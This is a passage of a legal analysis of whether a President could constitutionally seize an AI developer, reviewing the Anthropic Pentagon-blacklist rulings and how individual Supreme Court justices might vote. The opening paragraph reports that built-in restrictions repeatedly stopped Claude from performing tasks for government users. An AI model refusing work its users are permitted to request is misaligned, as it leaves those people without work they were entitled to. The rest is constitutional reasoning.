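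On September 25 a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The case involved a 2018 statute that lets an agency head exclude a technology supplier after finding in writing that this is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. The company and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether their contract barred the use of Claude in a military operation then under way overseas. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

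The different statutes explain part of the split. Before the D.C. Circuit ruled, government lawyers told it that Lin's decision concerned a separate action under a different law, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). But the judges also seem to have disagreed about how far to trust the Pentagon. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticized the D.C. Circuit for relying on a dictionary in key parts of its ruling when Congress's words pointed to a different set of threats.

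Neither ruling is final. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the panel had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would grant it, noting that the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings favoring the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government was expected to appeal the California ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

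Both designations rested on statutes, but Anthropic also brought a *Youngstown* claim in its California suit, and lost it. Anthropic argued that neither a statute nor the Constitution let the President order every federal agency to stop using its technology. Lin accepted the rule from *Youngstown* but found that the company's passing references to procurement laws and to Congress's power of the purse did not show that the President had clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. She also cited *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), in which the Supreme Court held that a President who exceeds his authority under a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution.

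An AI company facing seizure would have a much better *Youngstown* claim, because the order in the test case takes a private company's property, whereas a President who tells agencies which software to use is managing his own branch. *Dalton* would not bar that claim. The Court there distinguished the steel case because Truman's lawyers had conceded that no statute authorized the seizure, and the President in the test case relies on no statute. Lin also cited *Youngstown* to explain why she could stop agencies from carrying out the President's directive even though he was not a party to the suit.

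The D.C. Circuit's opinion would help the government because it accepts that a private developer's control over its own model can endanger national security. The President makes much the same claim about the company's choices in the test case. The Pentagon's remedy, however, was to stop buying. Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose its own AI suppliers. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that even Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government could simply not buy a model it disliked.

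### A race without a war

The D.C. Circuit was at its most deferential in April, when it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the Pentagon obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A company that has lost control of its whole business could show much greater harm, and a technological race with China, however serious, is not an active military conflict.

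The absence of fighting also matters to whether the President has the power to act. The best precedent for a President who takes private property before Congress acts may be the *Prize Cases* (1863). After the attack on Fort Sumter, Lincoln ordered a blockade of Southern ports, and the Navy captured merchant ships before Congress had authorized either step. The Court upheld the captures, 5–4. Justice Robert Grier wrote that a President must meet an insurrection or invasion with force and need not wait for a statute. Burton may have had something similar in mind in 1952, when he left open what a President could do about an imminent attack.

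China has not attacked the United States, and releasing a better AI model would not be an attack. Government lawyers would respond that waiting for an attack makes little sense if the side with the stronger AI has effectively won before any shooting begins. That argument is serious and might persuade Congress, but as a reading of Article II it is hard to limit. Computer chips, shipbuilding, batteries and medicines all matter in a long contest with China, and a President who may seize a company to stay ahead in one of them could probably seize companies in the rest. Truman had a more immediate case, with troops already in combat and a steel strike hours away.

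The government would also have to explain why the President could not go to Congress first. AI develops quickly enough that a delay of several months might do harm, but members of both parties have moved fast against a company linked to China. The House passed the first version of the TikTok law eight days after it was introduced, and President Biden signed the final version about six weeks later. If Congress would not move as fast to let a President take over an American company, its inaction would look more like a refusal than a lack of time.

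In autumn 2026 the American and Chinese governments were also holding talks about AI. It would be awkward for officials to swear that the country could not wait for Congress while their colleagues prepared for another meeting with Beijing. Judge Lin treated a similar mismatch between words and conduct as evidence against the Pentagon. But dangerous rivals do negotiate, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over limits on nuclear weapons while each kept thousands of them aimed at the other. The justices would also probably be slower than Judge Lin to draw that inference about a President's diplomacy, where they would trust their own judgment least.

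## How would Roberts, Kavanaugh and Barrett approach it?

An AI company fighting a seizure would need five votes. If Sotomayor, Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson voted for the company and Thomas and Alito voted for the President, as their recent votes on presidential power suggest, the company would need two of the other four justices and the government would need three. Gorsuch, who wrote 46 pages against the emergency tariffs, is probably the hardest of the four for the government to win. Without him, it would need all three of Roberts, Kavanaugh and Barrett.

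These three don't vote as a bloc on presidential power.

| Case | What was at stake | Roberts | Kavanaugh | Barrett |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trump v. United States* (2024) | A former President's immunity from prosecution | For the President | For | For, in most respects |
| *Trump v. Illinois* (2025) | Calling up the National Guard in Chicago | Against | Against, on a narrower ground | Against |
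| *Learning Resources* (2026) | Emergency tariffs | Against | For | Against |
| *Slaughter* (2026) | Firing an FTC commissioner | For | For | For |
| *Cook* (2026) | Firing a Federal Reserve governor | Against | Against | For |

The President did best with these three justices when he was fighting a prosecution or firing his own officials, except at the Federal Reserve. When he sent troops into a city or taxed importers, he lost Roberts and Barrett both times and Kavanaugh once. Seizing a company looks more like the troop and tariff cases. But he relied mainly on statutes in those cases, and five votes are a small sample, so what each justice has written about a President acting without Congress is better evidence.

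### Roberts on Robert Jackson

Like Robert Jackson, Roberts advised a President before he became a judge, working in the White House counsel's office under Ronald Reagan. At his confirmation hearing in September 2005, he named Jackson as a justice he admired, partly because Jackson had promoted broad executive power as attorney general but "took an entirely different view" after he joined the Court.

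Roberts made that remark during an exchange with Senator Patrick Leahy about the argument, in a 2002 Justice Department memo, that the federal ban on torture did not bind a President acting as commander in chief. Roberts answered that nobody is above the law, including the President, and that courts analyze such conflicts with Jackson's three categories. According to the hearing record of the Senate Judiciary Committee (2005), he added that a court would first ask whether Congress "specifically intended" to address the President's use of the power.

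Leahy then asked whether *Youngstown* was settled law. Roberts replied that the approach in the case had guided the Court since the 1950s. He thereby endorsed Jackson's method without committing himself to a result. Later, Senator Russell Feingold pressed him about a case on the detention of an American citizen as an enemy combatant. Roberts declined to choose among the opinions in the detention case but again called Jackson's analysis the appropriate one.

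The testimony is only mild evidence for the company, because nominees nearly always praise famous precedents and a judge can use Jackson's categories to rule for a President. Government lawyers might also cite Roberts's phrase "specifically intended." Congress has never specifically considered whether a President may take over an AI developer, so a strict reading of that test would put the case in Jackson's uncertain middle category. Three years after testifying, however, Roberts had to place a presidential order in one of the categories, and he did not require such specific intent from Congress.

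### What Roberts did in *Medellín*

In *Medellin v. Texas* (2008), Roberts rejected the Bush administration's claim that the president could make binding rules that override state law. José Medellín was a Mexican citizen on death row in Texas. The International Court of Justice had found that the United States violated a treaty by failing to tell him and dozens of other Mexican prisoners that they could contact their consulate, and it called for new reviews of their cases. President Bush issued a memorandum telling state courts to comply.

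The government argued first that the treaties implicitly authorized the memorandum, because the President has to be able to carry out the country's obligations. Roberts thought the treaties implicitly prohibited it. They had no force in American courts until Congress passed a law implementing them, and the Senate had approved them on that understanding. A President who gave them domestic force by himself was therefore acting against the Senate's implied will, which put him in Jackson's lowest category.

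No statute prohibited Bush's memorandum, and no senator had considered anything like it when approving the treaties. Roberts inferred a prohibition from the procedure that the Senate had expected a President to follow. The seizure laws would give him stronger grounds for inferring one, because Congress wrote down the conditions for taking over a factory. A justice who found an implied ban in *Medellín* should readily find one in the plant-seizure law.

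The administration's second argument was that the President could resolve disputes with foreign countries even without authority from the treaties, and it cited *Dames & Moore*. Roberts confined that case to the long practice of settling civil claims, and the government could not name any earlier case in which a President had issued a directive to state courts. Roberts also quoted the government's own earlier statements. It had called Bush's memorandum "unprecedented action" in an earlier case. In 1998, when the international court asked the United States to delay an execution in Virginia, government lawyers had told the Supreme Court that they could use only persuasion.

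Lawyers defending the AI order would have a similar problem. After Truman lost in the Supreme Court, he and later administrations went to Congress for the takeovers they wanted. Roberts would probably treat that as evidence of what Presidents believed they could do alone.

Medellín himself added a third argument, that the memorandum carried out the President's duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed. Roberts answered that this duty lets a President execute laws but not make them, quoting Black's statement that it "refutes the idea that he is to be a lawmaker". So Roberts has used both Jackson's categories and Black's reasoning against lawmaking by Presidents.

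The government could distinguish *Medellín* in several ways. Roberts stressed that Bush was interfering with state criminal law, which a seizure would not do. In a footnote, he agreed with the dissenters that it was hard to believe a President could never set aside state law while acting under a ratified treaty. Bush also invoked diplomatic interests in a dispute over consular rights, and a warning that China was about to gain a decisive military advantage would be more frightening.

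The last distinction is the best of them, but Roberts's reasoning gives it little support. He called Bush's interests "plainly compelling" but, without asking whether they were compelling enough, turned to the rule that a President's power must come from an act of Congress or the Constitution. In 2005, answering a question about the September 11 attacks, he had told Feingold that courts must keep a certain distance from "the passions of the moment".

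### Defiance of Congress

Roberts went further in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry*, the case about Jerusalem passports. His dissent, which Alito joined, begins by saying that the Court had never before "accepted a President's direct defiance" of an act of Congress in foreign affairs. He doubted that the President alone has the power to recognize foreign governments. The Constitution requires the President to receive ambassadors, but Roberts read this as a duty, listed among other duties, and thought it a weak basis for an exclusive power. He also argued that the President should lose even if the power were exclusive, because printing "Israel" as a birthplace at a citizen's request is not an act of recognition.

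He then listed cases that Presidents had lost after contradicting statutes in this field, starting with *Little v. Barreme* and including *Youngstown* and his own opinion in *Medellín*. He repeated Jackson's advice to examine claims of exclusive power with caution.

This dissent is probably the strongest evidence about Roberts's vote. If he would not let a President override Congress on a line in a passport, where the connection to diplomacy was obvious, he is unlikely to let one override Congress on who runs an American company. The dissent is a weaker precedent for the AI case because Congress had given the State Department an express command about the passports, but it has never passed a law forbidding a President to seize an AI developer. The company would need to combine the dissent with *Medellín*, which shows how readily Roberts finds that a President has defied Congress.

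Nine years later Roberts wrote the immunity opinion, in which he borrowed Jackson's phrase about exclusive power but left out the advice about caution. The subject of each case explains his record better than favoritism toward a President does, because favoritism is hard to reconcile with his votes on tariffs, the National Guard and the Federal Reserve.

### When Roberts sides with the executive

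Roberts's opinions for the President on removal, immunity and the entry of foreigners are one reason to doubt that he would vote against a seizure. Some of his older decisions about the war on terrorism may be another. In July 2005, as an appeals judge, he joined a ruling that let the government try Salim Hamdan, Osama bin Laden's former driver, before a military commission. The Supreme Court reversed it the following year, without Roberts taking part, because the commissions did not comply with laws passed by Congress. In *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), he dissented when the Court gave prisoners at Guantánamo Bay the right to challenge their detention. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), he wrote the opinion upholding a ban on giving even peaceful training to terrorist groups, and he deferred heavily to the government's view of the danger.

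But in each of those older cases, Roberts thought he was also deferring to Congress. The appeals court in *Hamdan* believed that Congress had authorized the commissions. In *Boumediene* he defended review procedures that Congress had enacted, and in *Humanitarian Law Project* he defended a criminal statute. The travel ban also rested on a broad grant of power in immigration law.

The removal and immunity cases are exceptions, because in them Roberts let the President prevail against Congress. Those cases concern the President's own office, either his control over the people who work under him or his exposure to prosecution for using his powers. To uphold the AI seizure, Roberts would have to extend the President's protection from Congress to a dispute over someone else's property, and nothing he has written comes close to that.

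Roberts therefore leans strongly toward striking the seizure down. War is most likely to change his mind. In the Supreme Court's tariff decision, he noted that the government had not relied on the President's war powers, and he avoided saying what those powers might allow. Dreeben (2026), in *Constitutional Duels in the Court’s Rejection of Trump’s Tariffs*, sees a possible loophole here, because "wartime" can be defined broadly and the administration has been willing to declare that the country faces various kinds of conflict. Roberts would find it much harder to strike down a seizure made during a naval battle over Taiwan than one based on a technological race.

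Dreeben, a former deputy solicitor general, also expects some justices to express doubts about a claimed emergency indirectly, by applying legal rules that limit the President without calling the emergency a fiction. That sounds much like Roberts. He could accept the President's account of the Chinese threat and still rule that seizing the company to address it requires an act of Congress.

### Kavanaugh's reading of the steel case

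Kavanaugh worked in George W. Bush's White House during and after the September 11 attacks, and he has written more about war powers than Roberts or Barrett. In November 2017, while still an appeals judge, he reviewed *Waging War*, a history by David Barron, another appeals judge. In the review, *Congress and the President in Wartime* (Kavanaugh 2017), he called Jackson's opinion the most influential text on the separation of powers in national security and complained that many people praise it without understanding it.

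His main point was that it is often hard to decide which category a case belongs in, because the judge has to interpret statutes. He used the steel seizure as an example. Jackson acknowledged that no statute specifically prohibited the seizure, but he put it in the lowest category because of a "phalanx" of related laws and failed proposals. Vinson, in dissent, thought the absence of an express prohibition put Truman in one of the two higher categories. Black in effect treated Congress as silent and ruled against Truman anyway.

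Kavanaugh read Black as holding that a President has no power in the middle category, "at least when taking action against U.S. citizens in the United States". If he follows that reading, he would side with the company even if the government persuades him that Congress never addressed the subject. But he was describing Black's opinion and did not say that he agreed with it. A few paragraphs later, he wrote that historical practice usually settles cases in the middle category. That approach would help the company almost as much, because Presidents have seized American businesses without a statute only a few times, and the Court rejected the most famous attempt.

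A greater risk for the company is that Kavanaugh might prefer Vinson's way of classifying the case. Kavanaugh puts great weight on the words of statutes, and judges who do so tend to distrust arguments from bills that Congress rejected. The company should therefore rely less on the amendment Congress voted down in 1947 and more on text that is in force, above all the plant-seizure law's requirement that the government first place an order. Even if Kavanaugh adopted Vinson's classification completely, he would still have to explain why Presidents have the underlying power, a point on which Vinson lost.

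Much of the review reports Barron's opinions, which are not necessarily Kavanaugh's. Barron argues that Presidents have only a few war-related powers that Congress can't restrict, such as supervising and dismissing officers, directing particular troop movements and repelling attacks. None of the powers on that list would cover seizing a data center. Kavanaugh called the historical case for Barron's position forceful without quite endorsing it. He wrote in his own voice that past cases, including *Youngstown*, suggest that courts perform their usual role in national security disputes if the plaintiff has standing, meaning a real injury that a court can remedy, though he doubted whether the Supreme Court would order a President to stop a war.

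### His earlier opinions

Two opinions from 2010 show both sides of Kavanaugh's thinking about judges and war. One concerned Ghaleb Al-Bihani, a Yemeni held at Guantánamo Bay who had cooked for a brigade allied with the Taliban. Al-Bihani argued that international law limited the government's power to detain him. When the full appeals court declined to rehear the case, Kavanaugh argued in a concurrence that judges should not use international norms to narrow a power that Congress had granted in the 2001 law authorizing force, unless Congress or a treaty with domestic effect had made those norms part of American law.

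Kavanaugh's Al-Bihani opinion shows how reluctant he is to let judges invent restrictions on the executive during a war. But he accepted that courts enforce the Constitution and statutes, and in that case a statute authorized the government's actions. An AI company would be asking him to enforce the most ordinary kind of restriction, that the president needs some legal authority to act.

The other opinion came in *El-Shifa*. In 1998 President Bill Clinton ordered a missile strike on a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan, and the owners sued. Most of the appeals judges dismissed the suit as a political question. Kavanaugh agreed that the owners should lose, but his reason was that their claims had no merit. He objected to using the political question doctrine against people who rely on a statute. He argued that when a court refuses to enforce a law that regulates the executive, it lets the President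 win in Jackson's lowest category without saying so and without making him show that his power is exclusive.

The same reasoning would make it harder for the government to avoid the plant-seizure law by calling the race with China a matter for politicians. It also fits Kavanaugh's 2013 opinion in *In re Aiken County*, a case about a planned nuclear waste site in Nevada. He wrote that a President may not ignore a statutory command because of a policy disagreement.

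At his 2018 confirmation hearing, Kavanaugh praised *Youngstown* as an example of judicial independence. For years he had called it one of the Court's greatest moments, along with *Marbury v. Madison*, *Brown v. Board of Education* and the ruling on Nixon's tapes. He could still distinguish *Youngstown* from the seizure of an AI company, but he would find it embarrassing to write an opinion that left the precedent with little force.

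In the Chicago case, Kavanaugh voted against the President but on narrower grounds than the majority. He thought it enough that the President had apparently not determined that the regular military was unable to enforce the law. He worried that the majority's broader reading might encourage Presidents to use regular troops instead of the Guard, and that it could cause trouble in a crisis nobody can foresee. That worry is the best hint of how the government could persuade him. He would want to know what happens if a President has to take control of a dangerous AI system within hours, and he would resist an opinion that seemed to rule that out forever. But he could address that concern in a narrow concurrence.

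### The foreign-affairs exception

Kavanaugh's tariff dissent is the main reason to doubt his vote. In it, joined by Thomas and Alito, he argued that the major questions doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs. He had made the same argument a year earlier in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a dispute over subsidies for telephone and internet service. There he wrote that Congress usually wants to give Presidents flexibility to protect the country, and that Presidents have some power over foreign affairs even when Congress has not acted.

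In his tariff dissent, Kavanaugh wrote that the major questions doctrine rests on the ideas that Congress should not hand its own powers to the executive too freely and that in practice it rarely means to do so through vague language. He argued that both ideas are much weaker in foreign affairs, because the Court has let Congress delegate broadly in that field since the early Republic and members of Congress know they cannot predict foreign crises. He quoted a footnote in which Robert Jackson distinguished delegations over internal affairs from those over external affairs.

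Kavanaugh gave two examples of cases in which the Court did not apply the doctrine. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), it read a general authorization of military force to include detaining an American citizen who had fought with the Taliban, although Congress had not mentioned detention. In *Dames & Moore*, it upheld the suspension of claims against Iran, though no statute specifically allowed it. He thought both cases would almost certainly have come out differently if the justices had demanded clear authorization.

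This exception doesn't help a President who claims no statutory authority. Kavanaugh summed up his own rule as an instruction to "Interpret the statute as written", and the test case has no statute. Removing the requirement that Congress speak clearly doesn't create a statute or make Article II a substitute for one.

Kavanaugh's reasons for the exception even count slightly against the seizure. He defended broad delegations partly by explaining that Congress stays in control of them. It can write a law narrowly, repeal or amend it later, refuse to confirm nominees or cut off funding. "Congress holds the cards", he wrote. Congress has less control over a President who draws his power directly from the Constitution, because it can't narrow a power that it didn't grant.

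Gorsuch had suggested that the exception should apply only where the President also has inherent or independent power under Article II, and Roberts seemed to lean the same way. In a footnote in the dissent, Kavanaugh objected that lawyers use "inherent" and "independent" interchangeably and without fixed meanings, as Jackson had complained in 1952. It would therefore be a little odd for him to uphold a seizure on inherent power alone. But the footnote gives the company only limited support, because he was trying to stop his colleagues from narrowing a President's statutory powers.

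Kavanaugh's readiness to classify tariffs as foreign affairs is more troubling for the company. He accepted that tariffs have large effects at home, but he thought most foreign policy measures do. He described tariffs as bargaining chips, citing duties that the administration imposed on India for buying Russian oil and reduced after India promised to stop. A government lawyer could argue that control over AI developers would be a bargaining chip with Beijing. This kind of argument failed for Bush in *Medellín*, where Kavanaugh did not sit, and it has a better chance with Kavanaugh than with Roberts.

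But in the same dissent, Kavanaugh emphasized that tariffs apply to goods arriving from abroad and "do not apply to goods produced in America". An American developer's model is produced in America. Regulating what crosses the border has been part of foreign policy since 1789, but deciding who manages a company in San Francisco has not, even if the Chinese government cares about the result.

The exception could matter a lot if the government also cited a statute. Kavanaugh counted six justices who would not apply the major questions doctrine in foreign affairs, including the three tariff dissenters and the three liberals, who reject the doctrine everywhere. Dreeben thinks the doctrine's supporters on the Court might come back together in other foreign affairs or security cases. If the doctrine did not apply, Kavanaugh might read the DPA's power to allocate "facilities" more broadly than Roberts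 or Gorsuch would. *Hamdi* shows the kind of inference he is willing to draw from general words, even against an American citizen on American soil. Kavanaugh's vote depends more than Roberts's or Barrett's on the assumption that the President claims no statute.

On that assumption, Kavanaugh would probably vote to strike the seizure down. The evidence is less one-sided than for Roberts, and more of it comes from what Kavanaugh wrote before joining the Court. But he has also voted against this President on the National Guard and the Federal Reserve, and his one major vote for broad emergency power depended on finding that Congress had granted it.

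### Barrett on who declares an emergency

Barrett, who had no comparable White House career, taught law at Notre Dame for 15 years before becoming a judge. One of her articles from that period, *Suspension and Delegation* (2014), is closer to the test case than most of her judicial opinions. It examines the clause that allows the government to suspend habeas corpus "in Cases of Rebellion or Invasion" when public safety requires it.

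Barrett began from the standard view that only Congress can suspend habeas corpus, but found that Congress had never really made the decision itself. Its laws covering the Civil War, the Ku Klux Klan's terror in the South, and the territories of Hawaii and the Philippines left Presidents or governors to decide when, where and for how long to suspend it, and often whether to suspend it at all. Barrett concluded that some delegation is unavoidable but that these laws delegated too much. In her view, Congress has to decide for itself that a rebellion or invasion has occurred and that public safety may require emergency power. It can't authorize the President in advance to make that judgment about a future crisis.

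The AI order depends on a President making that sort of judgment without any authorization from Congress. He decides that there is an emergency and that it justifies an extraordinary step, then takes it. If Barrett doubted that Congress could give a President so much discretion by statute, she is unlikely to think that he already has it.

The article covers only one clause, and she drew her conclusions partly from that clause's wording and history. No similar clause sets conditions for taking over a business. Losing control of a company is also less serious than being locked up without a hearing. The government could fairly argue that a strict rule for imprisonment has little bearing on property.

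However, the link to *Youngstown* is closer than that reply suggests. Jackson argued that because the framers expressly provided for extraordinary authority in a crisis only in the habeas clause, courts shouldn't add other emergency powers by implication. On Barrett's reading, even that one written power belongs to Congress, which can't simply delegate it. A justice who accepts both points has very little basis for recognizing an unwritten emergency power that the President can use alone. Barrett may be stricter than Jackson on habeas, because he cited Lincoln's suspension of it as an example of uncertain authority, while she treated the power as Congress's.

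### Barrett's separate opinions

Barrett's opinion in the immunity case also helps the company somewhat. She joined most of Roberts's opinion granting immunity, though she described the President's protection more narrowly. She agreed that Congress cannot make it a crime for a President to use a power that belongs to him alone. But she stressed that many government functions are shared, and that in those areas Congress may regulate a President's official conduct, sometimes through criminal law. Seizing industrial property for national defense is a good example of a shared function, because Congress has legislated on it extensively.

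Barrett's concurrence in the tariff case, a four-page reply to Gorsuch about the major questions doctrine, is easier to misuse. Gorsuch sees the doctrine partly as a way to protect Congress from an ambitious executive, while Barrett sees it only as a way to work out what a statute means. Three years earlier, in the student debt case, she illustrated this with a parent who gives a babysitter a credit card and says to make sure the children have fun. Taken literally, those words would cover a trip to an amusement park with a night in a hotel, but most people would understand that the parent didn't mean that.

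The example does not help a President who claims no statute, because here the parent has given the babysitter no instruction. Barrett's reasons for doubting enormous delegations start with Article I, which gives "all legislative Powers" to Congress. She expects Congress "to make the big-time policy calls itself". If the AI order makes a policy call of that size, her premise tends to support Black's conclusion that only Congress could have made it. She has not said where lawmaking ends and executive action begins, so this is an inference.

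Barrett's concurrence could also help the government. "[I]f the Constitution permits Congress to give the Executive a particular power," she asked Gorsuch, "who are we to get in the way?" She accepted that hints less obvious than an express grant can be enough to show that Congress has given a power away. If the government found a plausible statute, she would read it without a bias against the President. But she wouldn't favor him either, and in the tariff case she joined every part of Roberts's opinion.

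Barrett's vote in *Cook* should worry the company most. She sided with the President when Roberts and Kavanaugh did not, so the company can't assume she will follow Roberts. But *Cook*, like *Slaughter*, concerned control of people who hold government office.

Barrett prefers historical evidence from around the time of ratification, which also makes the government's case harder. To satisfy her, the government would need founding-era evidence that executive power included taking private property within the United States in peacetime without a law authorizing it. Even the residual-power scholars do not claim that it did.

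Barrett would probably vote to strike the seizure down. Her vote is a little easier to predict than Kavanaugh's but harder than Roberts's. She has written less about presidential emergencies as a judge, and her most relevant work is an article about a different clause.

If all three voted for the company, they might still disagree about the reason. Roberts has been willing to infer a prohibition from the way Congress has legislated on a subject. Barrett would look first for a grant of power in the original meaning of Article II and might stop when she found none. Kavanaugh would probably want to rely on the conditions in the plant-seizure law and leave open what a President could do during an attack. The narrowest of these grounds would be enough to return the company to its owners, but a later President could still argue that the rule doesn't cover a different kind of seizure at a more dangerous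 time.

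## How would Thomas and Alito approach it?

Thomas and Alito sided with the President in all five main recent cases on presidential power: immunity, the National Guard, tariffs, the FTC and the Federal Reserve. An AI company planning cautiously would count both as votes for the government. But none of those cases was about whether a President may take private property without a statute. When President Bush claimed in *Medellín* that he could bind state courts with a memorandum, both justices joined all of Roberts's opinion rejecting that claim.

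### Thomas on who protects the country

Thomas set out his view of presidential power over security in *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004). Most of the justices thought Yaser Hamdi, an American citizen the government was holding as an enemy combatant, was entitled at least to a fair chance to dispute that label. Thomas alone accepted the government's whole case. He wrote that the founders gave the President "primary responsibility" for national security, and the power to carry it out, because one person can act with unity, secrecy and speed. He argued that judges lack the information to second-guess national security decisions, so they should treat the President's findings of fact as virtually conclusive.

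He also warned judges that when Congress gives a President broad authority in this field, they should not infer that it meant to deny him powers it did not list. Government lawyers would use that warning against the company's claim that the plant-seizure law implicitly forbids other seizures.

But Thomas limited both points in the same opinion. He wrote that whether the President has the authority he claims is a "judicial question", and he deferred most strongly on the facts. He thought a President might well have inherent authority to detain people fighting American troops, but he did not decide this because Congress had authorized force after the September 11 attacks. He also explained that *Youngstown* was different because Congress had not left the seizure of private property "an open field", in Robert Jackson's words, but had covered it with policies inconsistent with Truman's order,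 including the plant-seizure law.

Two years later, in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), Thomas dissented when the Court rejected President Bush's military commissions. He repeated his account of the President's responsibility for security and accused the majority of failing to respect the executive's military judgment. He again placed the case in Jackson's category of greatest presidential power, because he thought Congress had authorized the commissions. Neither case required him to uphold a President who acted without a statute, and both concerned men captured abroad during a war.

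### Thomas's theory of foreign affairs

In *Zivotofsky*, the Jerusalem passport case, Thomas went further than any other justice, writing only for himself that the Constitution assigns some foreign affairs powers expressly and gives the "residual" ones to the President through the Vesting Clause. Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* explains that he used the clause to strike down the passport law without adopting the majority's view of the power to recognize governments. Just Security described the opinion as a set of propositions that no party had argued and no colleague supported.

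A government lawyer would open with this opinion, but Thomas voted against the President on part of the same law. That part covered the birth report that a consulate issues to an American child born abroad. Thomas reasoned that Congress could regulate the report under its power over naturalization. A SCOTUSblog contributor who defends his approach says that the President's unlisted powers cannot override a power the Constitution gives to Congress. Even if Thomas treated the race with China as foreign affairs, the President's unlisted powers would therefore have to yield to the seizure laws.

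His description of the executive's external power also leaves out most of what the Secretary would do. In the tariff case he described that power as covering a state's transactions "with any other independent state", which would not include running a company in San Francisco.

### Where Thomas draws the line on property

Thomas joined Kavanaugh's dissent in the Supreme Court's tariff decision and also wrote his own, which no other justice joined. He believes the Constitution forbids Congress from delegating what he calls core legislative power, so he had to explain why Congress could still let a President set import duties. His explanation is directly relevant to whether a President could seize a company.

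Thomas defined core legislative power as the power to make rules that set the conditions for depriving people of life, liberty or property. He found it in Article I and in the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process, which the founders modeled on Magna Carta. Under Magna Carta, the Crown could take away a free man's rights only by "the law of the land". By the founding, Thomas wrote, that phrase meant statutes and the common law, not rules made by the King alone. He cited the *Case of Proclamations* (1611), in which Chief Justice Edward Coke rejected a royal ban on new buildings in London because the King could not create an offense without Parliament.

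Article I also gives Congress powers that once belonged to the Crown, such as raising armies, granting copyrights and regulating foreign trade. Thomas thinks Congress may delegate these because they do not involve setting rules for taking away core private rights. Nobody at the founding had a right to import goods, so he sees an import duty as a charge for a privilege.

| Government action | What Thomas thinks is at stake | May Congress delegate it? |
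|---|---|---|
| Punishing people who ship drugs between states | Core private rights | No |
| Imposing taxes inside the country | Core private rights | No |
| Charging duties on imports | A privilege | Yes |
| Charging a rancher to graze sheep on federal land | A privilege | Yes |

An AI company's rights to its buildings and servers in the United States are clearly core private rights. Thomas quoted the legal scholar Michael McConnell's definition of strictly legislative authority as "the power to make rules binding on persons or property within the nation". The tariff dispute was about whether Congress had given the President a power and whether it was allowed to do so. In the test case, Congress has given him no power to seize the company. If Congress cannot give the President the power to set the terms on which people lose their property, it is hard to see how he could already have it.

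Thomas's wording covers the order even if the government argues that an order applying to one company is not a general rule, because he wrote that the government may not take these rights on the basis of "a rule (or a will) not enacted by the legislature". Promising compensation would not be enough either, because paying for something does not give the government authority to take it.

Thomas is plainly willing to find presidential power that no statute grants, and that should worry the company. In a footnote to the dissent, he wrote that the Court "has even suggested" that Presidents have inherent power to impose import duties in peacetime, although the government had conceded that they do not. He relied on *Cross v. Harrison* (1854), which concerned officials who collected duties in California after the Mexican War, before Congress had extended the customs laws there. In the travel ban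 case, he had written that a President has inherent authority to exclude foreigners.

So far, though, he has found it only at the border or abroad. He explained *Cross* partly by saying that nobody may bring in foreign goods without the sovereign's permission. An order like the one in June, which cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models, would therefore trouble him much less than an order seizing the models.

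### What might persuade Thomas?

A government lawyer could argue that the weights fall on the other side of Thomas's line because they are intellectual property. In *Oil States Energy Services v. Greene's Energy Group* (2018), Thomas wrote for the Court that a patent is a public franchise, so Congress may let an agency cancel one without a court. But he cautioned that patents could still be property under the Due Process and Takings Clauses. AI developers also protect their weights mainly through secrecy rather than patents, and the Secretary in the test case would take over physical property and contracts too.

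Older history might help the government more, since Thomas often starts from the powers of the Crown. In 1606, English judges decided that the King's men could dig on private land for saltpeter, an ingredient of gunpowder, because the defense of the realm required it. The government could argue that national defense now requires computing power in the same way. But the judges also required the diggers to leave the land as they had found it, and the Constitution later moved the power to raise and support armies from the Crown to Congress.

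The Third Amendment is an even better answer for a justice who cares about text. It allows the government to house soldiers in private homes during wartime only "in a manner to be prescribed by law". Jackson pointed out in *Youngstown* that even a wartime President therefore needs authorization from Congress to take over housing for troops. It would be strange if he could take a data center in peacetime without it.

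The best narrow argument to make to Thomas probably comes from the common law, which he counts as part of the law of the land. In *Mitchell v. Harmony* (1851), the Court made an Army officer pay for forcing a trader to bring his goods along on an expedition in Mexico. It accepted that an officer may take private property without consent if the danger is immediate and the need too urgent for delay, but this officer had not shown such an emergency. If Chinese agents were copying a model's weights, Thomas might let the government take control of the servers until it had stopped them, but the exception does not cover an AI race that may last for years.

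Thomas's dissent in *Trump v. Cook* contains arguments that would help the President and others that would help the company. When the Supreme Court (2026) let Lisa Cook stay at the Federal Reserve while she sued, Thomas argued that courts must presume the President's stated reasons valid. He would also require most people who sue federal officials in equity to show a violation of "a specific prohibition in a statute", and no statute expressly prohibits the AI seizure. The company would reply that its claim rests on the Constitution. Thomas rejected Cook's due process claim because a public office is not property, but that reasoning would not defeat a claim by the company, whose servers are property. He also accepted that a court may stop an official's "tortious conduct" against a plaintiff, and occupying a company's building without legal authority would be trespass, a common tort.

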